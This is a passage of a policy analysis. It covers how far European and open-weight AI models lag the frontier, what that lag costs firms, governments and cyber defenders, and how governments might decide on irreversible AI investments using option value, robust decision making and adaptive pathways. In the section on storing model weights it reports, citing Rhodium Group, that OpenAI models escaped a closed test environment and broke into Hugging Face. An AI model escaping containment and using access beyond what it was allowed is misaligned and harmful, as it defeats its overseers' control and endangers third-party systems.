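At the end of 2025, the best European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading models, according to Negele and colleagues. Mistral's strongest model scored 75 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while a DeepSeek model scored 85 per cent and an Anthropic model scored 88 per cent. Mistral's model also cost more than DeepSeek's, at $2 to $5 per million tokens compared with $0.50 to $2.

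A European ministry can also download a Chinese or American model, and the best of these are closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months from January 2026.

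Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that these averages hide large differences between abilities. In hacking and cyber defence, the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

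The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A ministry that needs six months to test and install a model falls another six months behind. It would have the same delay with an American model, so slow installation is no reason to prefer either.

### Turning months into capability

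METR, an American non-profit, measures AI models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

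At that pace, a lag of *m* months divides the time horizon by 2^(*m*/3.6). The table assumes that a model's lag on METR's tasks equals its lag on the broader indexes.

| Alternative | Lag | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Horizon if the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| Average open-weight gap in Epoch AI's data | 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
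| Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | 3.1 | 9 hours |
| European models, if still as far behind as in late 2025 | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 10 | 3 to 9 hours |

Staff can often divide a long job into shorter ones and check each result, so a factor of three does not mean that a country gets only a third as much work out of its AI. Part of the disadvantage is the extra supervision this requires. METR chooses tasks that are hard to divide, but much office work is easier to split up.

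The tasks are unusual in other ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can mark the answers. The human times come from capable people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. Even within this set, models perform unevenly. On tasks that take people about two hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

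Statisticians have tested the method with mixed results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal factors need not mean equal progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The factors in the table depend only on the doubling time, so they are more reliable than the horizons in hours. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would change the factor for a 12-month lag from 10 to between 8 and 13.

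A more serious objection is that ordinary work may not follow the trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons of the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is typical, a six-month lag shortens the horizon for ordinary office work by considerably less than a factor of three. Naam's comparison relies on an estimated conversion between two measures, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

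METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A country with last year's model is missing very little on work like this so far.

### Companies

Leicht expects being behind the frontier to matter in three areas: competition between companies, government capacity and national security. His example for companies is high-frequency trading, where firms pay for infrastructure that saves microseconds. But in trading, the fastest firm gets the whole deal, however small its lead. A furniture maker with slightly worse design software may lose only a few orders, because its customers also care about price, delivery and trust.

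Negele and colleagues offer some evidence that small lags cost AI companies a lot of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, while Mistral expected $60 million for the year. They think this points to a market in which the winner takes most of the sales. But Mistral also had far less money and fewer existing customers, and these figures are for companies that sell AI. A carmaker that uses a Mistral model does not fall behind its rivals by anything like the same ratio.

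For companies that use AI, what a model can do seems to matter more than how old it is. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it was released in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in 2026. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast is large for two models with fairly similar lags. Once open-weight models are good enough for a job, being three months behind stops mattering for that job.

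Many American companies choose cheaper models even though they can buy the best ones on general sale. Rhodium Group describes them moving routine work to open-weight models and keeping frontier models for the most complex jobs. Some also run models on their own machines to protect trade secrets. A large share of OpenRouter's traffic goes to Chinese open-weight models, which fits this pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla study found that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind American frontier models and drastically cheaper.

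Using an older model saves money only if the lower price outweighs the cost of fixing its extra mistakes. Suppose a frontier model does a job for €100 and a year-old equivalent does it for €30, in line with the 70 per cent annual fall in the cost of a given quality that Zhang and colleagues estimated. If the older model fails on one more job in every five than the frontier model does, it is still cheaper as long as repairing a failure costs less than €350. The repair is likely to cost less than that for a marketing text or a first draft of a contract, but it would cost far more for a design error in a bridge.

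Software companies probably lose the most from being behind the frontier, because METR's tasks resemble their work. Programmers on OpenRouter also move to newer models within weeks, whereas translators hardly switch. A middle power whose economy depends on software exports therefore has a stronger reason to pay for frontier access than one that mostly exports food or machine tools.

### Public offices

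Leicht worries that AI-written filings, lawsuits and letters will reach government faster than officials can deal with them. He gives no measurements, and the volume probably depends more on how many people use AI than on how good the best model is. A benefits office that receives ten times as many appeals can sort them with a three-month-old model, but it needs enough computing power, permission to use AI on personal files, and staff to make the decisions.

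Better models matter more to a government office when someone is trying to outwit it. A company with a frontier model may find a gap in a tax law that the tax authority's older model misses. The authority could buy frontier access for the few dozen specialists who check complicated returns and give everyone else a cheaper model.

### Cyber defence

In cyber defence, a small lead can decide whether defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploits it or attackers get in before anyone else knows it exists. Leicht says research consistently finds that more advanced models are better at both attack and defence, but that nobody yet knows which side gains more.

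Rhodium Group says Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit such unknown flaws on a large scale without human help. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. Many hospitals, utilities and local authorities in allied countries have had no access to it. Fable 5, the version on general sale, is an imperfect substitute because its safeguards may block some defensive work along with attacks.

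Organisations without access still benefit from the work of those that have it. When an American partner finds a flaw in a common operating system and the maker releases a fix, a hospital in Lisbon can install it. But outsiders are unlikely to search the hospital's own patient-record system, or software that only Portuguese tax offices use. Published fixes also carry a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. More frequent fixes therefore help well-staffed organisations most and may leave slow ones worse off.

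How much a delay hurts a defender depends on how soon attackers get similar models. Criminals can download open-weight models, which are 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If an ally gets a restricted model three months after the first partners, it has three or four months to search its systems for vulnerabilities before anyone can download something comparable. If it has to wait seven months, it has no head start. Hostile states may move faster than criminals, since they can steal models or build their own. Rhodium Group expects China to have Mythos-level capability within months.

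These lags may not predict how long open-weight developers will take to match Mythos, which was an unusually large step forward. If they take longer than usual, allies will have more time, but so will the American organisations that already have it.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how partners and excluded organisations have fared. Making one would be difficult, because a flaw fixed in time leaves no victims, and companies often discover a break-in months later or never. The case that unequal access has hurt allies therefore rests on what the models can do rather than on a count of known attacks. The EU's agency could supply better evidence. It had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber before it got Mythos 5, so it could run both on the same public software and count the serious flaws that only Mythos finds. If there are few, the three-month wait did little damage.

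### Will the supply of open-weight models last?

A country that relies on open-weight models needs developers to keep releasing good ones, and Leicht doubts they will. Giving away an impressive model makes it harder to earn revenue, and the danger of misuse grows with the model's abilities. A fast follower's costs may also rise with those of the frontier, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. Chinese developers could keep releasing models to take customers from American developers, then stop once other countries depend on those models.

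There are early signs of this. Epoch AI's data list two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba has released the weights of others. But Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so not all of the best Chinese models are closed.

Washington could also slow the supply of Chinese models. American officials accuse Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rhodium Group reports calls for a crackdown, along with limits on Chinese companies' use of American data centres and on the equipment China needs to make chips. Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power holds them back. If distillation explains much of how they keep up, a successful crackdown would lengthen the lag for every country that uses their models, including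 American allies.

The most capable cyber models are the most likely to stop being freely available. Rhodium Group thinks fear of uncontrolled hacking is pushing both Washington and Beijing towards a shared system for restricting powerful models. Such a system would probably leave ordinary models for translation or accounting available, but it might restrict an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. This would help defenders by keeping the model from criminals, but it would also make defenders more dependent on the two governments.

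Allies may also ban Chinese models themselves or come under American pressure to do so. Rhodium Group wants the United States and its partners to adopt common security standards that keep Chinese technology out of sensitive networks. Comparing Ergo, an American open-weight model, with the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an estimate of how much capability a country would lose under a ban. On 3 December, Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi, which is a factor of about 1.7 in the length of tasks the models can complete. Many governments might accept that for a defence ministry, though perhaps not for the whole economy. The estimate depends on Ergo alone, and its weights had come out only two days earlier.

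A government can protect itself against some of this by storing copies of the best weights as they appear, since it may not be able to download them in a crisis. Rhodium Group recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where many people download open-weight models. A stored copy would still fall behind quickly. If releases stopped when the best open-weight model was three months behind the frontier, the copy would be 15 months behind a year later. At METR's doubling rate, its time horizon would then be one-eighteenth of the frontier's.

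### If AI speeds up AI research

All of these estimates assume that followers keep pace, but they may not if the leading laboratories use their own models to build better ones. A laboratory with a stronger model could then do its research faster and increase its lead, as Negele and colleagues expect.

There is evidence that this has started. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic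 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its speed, and the follower's speed stays the same. A year later, the leader is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace. The lag in calendar time has grown only from 3 months to 7.5, because the leader now makes more progress each month. A government that tracked only calendar time would underestimate how much capability it was missing.

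Followers may speed up too, since they also use AI agents to write code. The gap between public models has not widened so far. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. A laboratory could pull far ahead internally while the gap between public models stayed at three months.

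Judgement may also limit the acceleration. If models cannot design a useful evaluation or choose a promising line of research, people still have to do it, and the work can't go much faster than they do. Better results on METR's open-ended tasks would therefore be a warning sign, and so would a longer lag at release for several open-weight models in a row. Any government with a few technical evaluators can track both.

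The gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones is harder to see. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well AI does their own staff's work, and Naam wants Anthropic to do the same. A middle power that offers an American developer a data centre site could ask in return for regular confidential figures on the gap.

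## How to weigh commitments that cannot be undone

A government preparing for AGI can permanently lose money by buying a system it doesn't need and can't resell for what it cost, or lose access by waiting until nobody will sell it the chips or model it wants. Postponing the decision protects the money, but the government can buy later only if someone is still willing to sell.

Environmental economists have studied irreversible commitments for half a century. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a law that makes power companies cut their emissions. Waiting would let scientists learn more about the harm before companies spend money on filters that they can't recover, but the pollution that builds up in the meantime may last for generations. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion, and waiting ten years before deciding is better than acting now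 by $87 million. If the pollution clears half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million.

Governments may also lose some opportunities by waiting. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some preparations, such as agreeing to share power and reforming slow-moving institutions, are feasible only before AI starts to speed up research dramatically. Countries may agree more easily on how to share power while none of them knows which will have the most.

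Few of these losses are total, and the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. A government can usually sell used chips at some price, and a missed chance may come back on worse terms.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea for decisions about land and nature. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest an owner could clear for farming. The farm's income is easy to predict, but nobody knows what the forest is worth because scientists haven't studied most of its species.

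An owner who has to decide today whether to clear a forest for a farm compares the farm's income with the forest's expected value. That comparison leaves out a better plan, which is to keep the forest for a few years, find out what it is worth, and clear it only if it is worth little. Because a cleared forest can't be brought back, leaving out this plan makes clearing look better than it is.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to build it later with better information, and they count that loss as part of the factory's cost. A project can therefore have an expected profit and still not be worth starting yet. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the two versions of option value, but both depend on the decision being hard to reverse and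 the future being uncertain.

Waiting has this value only if it brings information. Ben Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is that a company should invest once delay would cost more than the company can expect to gain from what it would learn. Sarma and colleagues warn that experts may keep disagreeing about AGI until events settle the question. A government that waits a year may therefore learn little about when AGI will arrive, though it could learn a good deal about whether access agreements hold.

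Waiting keeps options open only if the chance to act remains. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines cases in which failing to act does the permanent damage. An authority that protects a lake from pollution can relax the rules if it later learns that the lake was never in danger. But if it waits and the trout die out, cleaner water may not bring them back, so keeping its options open means spending money on protection now.

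Even where both conditions hold, option value may be small. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A finance ministry should probably check its basic estimates of costs and benefits before refining them to account for option value.

### A worked example

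Suppose a coalition of middle powers is considering whether to build the frontier laboratory that Leicht estimated would cost $500 billion. The coalition can start now or decide in a year. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

- **Building now costs 500.** This is Leicht's estimate.
- **Building a year later costs 700.** This extends to a year his estimate that six months' delay adds at least 100.
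- **A system the coalition needs is worth 2,000**, compared with never having one. This is an assumption.
- **A year without a needed system costs 100.** This is an assumption.
- **A system the coalition doesn't need resells for 150.** This is an assumption, equal to about half of what the plan spends on chips and data centres.
- **After a year, the coalition knows for certain whether it needs the system.** This is an assumption, and a generous one.

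| | The coalition needs the system | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 150 − 500 = −350 |
| Wait, and late building is still possible | 2,000 − 100 − 700 = 1,200 | 0 |
| Wait, and the chance closes | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the coalition needs the system. Building now yields 1,500*p* − 350(1 − *p*) on average. If late building remains possible, waiting yields 1,200*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 350/650, so building now is better only if *p* is above about 54 per cent.

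At a *p* of 30 per cent, building now yields 205 on average, while waiting yields 360. Building now would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because 205 is better than nothing. But the coalition would give up the difference of 155, which is the option value, by committing itself today.

The 2,000 does not affect the 54 per cent threshold, because if the coalition needs the system, it gets it whether it builds now or waits. Waiting costs 300 if the system is needed and saves 350 if it isn't. Pindyck finds something similar in his pollution model and links it to Bernanke's "bad news principle", by which the value of waiting depends on the mistake that waiting could prevent. Even if AGI will be enormously valuable, that is therefore not a reason to build now, so long as the coalition can still build later.

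The threshold above which building now is better depends heavily on how much the coalition learns by waiting. If it gets a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, instead of certainty, and follows it, the threshold is 31 per cent. If it learns nothing, it will face the same decision a year later at a higher price, and the threshold is 19 per cent.

The threshold is also 19 per cent if the chance to build later disappears. Waiting then yields nothing, so building now is better if its expected value is above zero, which requires 1,850*p* to exceed 350.

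### Paying to keep the chance open

The coalition could also pay for a first stage, such as sites, grid connections, a core team and reservations for chips. In this example, the first stage costs 50, keeps the chance open for a year and cuts the later cost from 700 to 600. The coalition ends up with 2,000 − 100 − 600 − 50 = 1,250 if it needs the system, and loses the 50 if it doesn't.

If waiting would mean losing the opportunity, the first stage is the best choice when *p* is between about 4 and 55 per cent. A minister who puts *p* at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent could therefore support the same plan. Even people who are fairly convinced by Leicht's argument may fall within this range. Someone who thinks frontier AI is 70 per cent likely to be decisive and foreign supply is 70 per cent likely to fail should put the chance of both at 49 per cent, if the two are independent.

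If the coalition could build late anyway, the first stage is the best choice only between 50 and 55 per cent. Nearly all of its value comes from preserving an option that would otherwise be lost. A ministry that asks for money for such a stage should have to name that option and explain how the money would preserve it.

Splitting a project into stages creates an option only if the project meets three requirements. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, takes these from earlier research: a credible right to proceed, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision later. A half-prepared site with no way to get chips doesn't meet the first requirement, and a programme that no government would dare to cancel doesn't meet the third.

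### Three rules for choosing

The coalition still has to choose, even if its members can't agree on *p*. Only one of the three rules needs a probability. The table covers the case in which waiting means losing the chance. Regret is the difference between what a choice yielded and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances.

| | Average result if *p* is 30% | Largest regret | Worst result |
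|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 205 | 350 | −350 |
| First stage | **340** | **250** | −50 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,500 | **0** |

To maximise **expected value**, the coalition chooses the option with the best average result. It waits if *p* is below 4 per cent, pays for the first stage if *p* is between 4 and 55 per cent, and builds now if *p* is higher.

Under the rule of **smallest maximum regret**, the coalition works out how far each choice could fall short of the best result, then picks the choice with the smallest possible shortfall. If it waits and turns out to need the system, it misses a gain of 1,500. If it builds and doesn't need the system, it loses 350. The first stage never leaves it more than 250 short, so it chooses that.

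**Best worst case.** The coalition looks only at the worst result of each choice. Waiting can never yield less than zero, so it waits.

This last answer depends on the baseline used to count gains and losses. The example treats the system as a gain of 2,000 over never having it. Suppose the coalition instead counts going without a needed system as a loss of 2,000 and measures everything from its present position. Then the worst result is −2,000 for waiting, −750 for the first stage and −500 for building now, so under the same rule it should build now. The possible outcomes are the same, as are the regrets and the ranking of choices by expected value. Two countries could therefore follow the same cautious-sounding rule and make opposite choices if one sees AGI as a bonus and the other sees it as a threat to what it already has.

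The regret rule is fragile in a different way. If the price after the first stage is 1,000, the figure Leicht fears, the largest regret of the first stage rises from 250 to 650, and under the rule the coalition should build now. It should also build now if there is any possibility, however unlikely, that the first stage fails to keep the chance open, because the first stage's regret would then be 1,550 and the rule doesn't take likelihood into account.

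The expected-value thresholds move too. Each row below changes one assumption in the closing-chance case.

| Changed assumption | Building now beats waiting above | First stage is best between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 4% and 55% |
| A needed system is worth 1,000 | 41% | 17% and 55% |
| An unneeded system has no resale value | 25% | 4% and 64% |
| The project produces a working system only half the time | 38% | 12% and 60% |
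| The price after the first stage is 1,000 | 19% | 6% and 32% |
| The first stage keeps the chance open only half the time | 19% | 8% and 25% |

In every row, the first stage is best for some range of *p*. But a coalition that put *p* at 40 per cent would build immediately under either of the last two assumptions. The coalition might do better to find out whether 50 billion buys a chance to build later, and at what price, before arguing about the date of AGI.

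### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today will serve long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

In slides on the method, Lempert (2015) describes it as running the analysis backwards. Planners normally agree on assumptions first and then work out the best decision. Here they begin with a proposed plan, look for the conditions in which it fails, and improve it. People who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on what to do. Applied to the laboratory, the steps look like this:

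1. **Propose a plan and define failure.** The plan is the first stage. Failure is a regret of more than 350, the most that the coalition could regret building now.
2. **List possible futures.** The coalition needs the system or doesn't. The later price is 600, 700 or 1,000. The first stage keeps the chance open or fails to. That makes 12 combinations, and a full study would run hundreds or thousands on a computer.
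3. **Find the failures.** The plan fails in four of the 12. In three, the coalition needs the system and the chance has closed. In the fourth, the chance is open but the price has reached 1,000.
4. **Change the plan.** Suppose the coalition could pay another 30 for contracts that fix the later price at 600. The regret in the fourth future falls from 650 to 280, which is no longer a failure.
5. **Test it again and decide what to accept.** Three failures remain, all from a chance that closed anyway. The members can look for a stronger guarantee, build now, or accept the risk.

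The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the American West, used robust decision making in its 2012 study of the Colorado River. The method let the seven states that share the river compare ways to prevent shortages without first agreeing on one forecast of rainfall and demand. The bureau's planners have had their own guide to the method, *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making*, since 2021.

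Four failures in 12 futures do not mean the plan has a one-in-three chance of failing. If an analyst added a fourth possible price of 1,200, the plan would fail in six futures out of 16, although the world would be no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their work on AI crises. Planners who assign no weights still weight scenarios implicitly by choosing which ones to include, and assigning explicit weights would return them to forecasting.

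### Planning the next steps in advance

Robust decision making tests a plan, while adaptive pathways set out what should follow when the plan stops working. Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues published the method in 2013. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook, treats both among five approaches to such problems. For a middle power's AI supply, the steps might be these:

1. **Set a goal and find out when the present policy will fail to meet it.** The goal might be to keep hospitals and tax offices running. Buying hosted models meets it until a supplier stops selling.
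2. **List the alternatives and the limits of each.** Open-weight models on public machines would survive a cut-off, but only while they are good enough for the work.
3. **Map which steps can follow which.** A site with spare power can later hold the government's own chips or an American developer's. A contract that ties every office to one supplier makes most later steps harder.
4. **Choose a route and take the first step.** A first step that leads to several useful routes is worth more than an equally cheap one that leads to a single route.
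5. **Choose signposts that appear early enough.** If a data centre takes two years to build, the warning has to come at least two years before the country needs it.
6. **Monitor the signposts and revise the map.** The government moves to the next step when a signpost appears, or redraws the map if conditions have changed in a way nobody expected.

Dutch flood planners keep their options open. They can raise a dike in stages and keep the land beside it free of buildings in case they have to widen it. A government does much the same when it secures a site and a grid connection for a data centre but leaves the chips for later.

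The comparison with flood defences is weakest on timing. Engineers can measure the sea's slow rise, but Anthropic's customers had no usable warning before the company switched off Fable 5. A pathway can help a government decide when to build a second data centre, but anything it needs on the first day of a cut-off, such as a tested backup model, has to be in place beforehand.

Isaak Mengesha, the crisis study's lead author, also recommends robust decision making for frontier AI in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). He finds that developers' safety policies are fairly strong on when one company may release a model, but weak on adapting to shocks that affect everyone. He expects either paralysis or improvisation in a crisis if there are no shared triggers and steps agreed in advance. Governments that can't agree on an automatic response to a trigger could at least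 agree on which options to have ready.

### Where the methods run into trouble

There are no past AGIs from which to estimate *p*. Thresholds help, because it is easier to say that a chance lies between 4 and 55 per cent than to give a single number. But the lower threshold falls as the assumed value of the system rises. If a needed system were worth 10,000, the first stage would be better than waiting at a *p* of only about 0.5 per cent. The argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much has the same weakness.

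The classic models also assume that information arrives whether or not anyone invests, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann state explicitly. This fits a government waiting to see whether AI progress slows, but a government can't learn to run a secure computing site just by watching other countries do it. In Tewari's model, a pilot builds skills that an organisation can't get by waiting, and it is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds the pilot's cost.

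Tewari, an investor, also finds that faster AI progress can be a reason to delay the largest commitment, because a system installed today may benefit from only part of later improvements. Suppose a company has a 75 per cent chance of wanting to adopt AI later, and deploying it now would raise its skills by a quarter. Faster progress then strengthens the case for waiting if today's system would gain less than 60 per cent of the improvement. Trained staff and a well-connected site would probably reach that threshold more easily than a hall full of current chips.

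Leicht would object to the first stage. He told 80,000 Hours that a coalition should set up "the biggest possible thing you can" rather than start small, because he expects half measures to produce a fast follower that depends on subsidies. If he is right, 50 billion would sustain a respectable programme but preserve no real chance of reaching the frontier. His objection is stronger against a small laboratory that trains models than against sites and power lines, which a full-scale project would need anyway.

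Lobbies also form around first stages, just as they do around national champions. The example assumes that the coalition stops if it turns out not to need the system. If lobbying instead keeps the project going in 40 per cent of such cases, the expected loss from an unneeded first stage rises from 50 to 230, and the range in which a first stage is the best choice shrinks from 4–55 per cent to about 16–32 per cent.

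Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, considers both political inflexibility and sunk costs reasons to hold back. A coalition could limit the problem by giving the first stage a fixed end date and requiring a new vote before more money is spent.

The example also treats *p* and the later price as independent of the coalition's actions, which may change both. Washington might respond to a first stage by restricting chip exports, which would eliminate the opportunity the money was meant to preserve. Or it might offer better access to American models to make the project unnecessary, in which case the 50 billion would have been well spent even if nobody ever built the laboratory. If several groups of countries prepared at once, they would bid against one another for chips and electrical equipment and raise the later price for all of them. Tewari's model leaves out strategic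 competition, so it does not account for these effects.

Flexibility can even be harmful within a coalition. Each member wants to keep the right to leave, but if all of them have it, none can count on the others to pay, so Leicht wants members to commit money they can't recover. A compromise would be to lock in only the 50 billion and let each country decide later whether to join the main project. If five members split a second stage of 600 billion equally, each would owe 120 billion, and a single departure would raise that to 150 billion for the other four.
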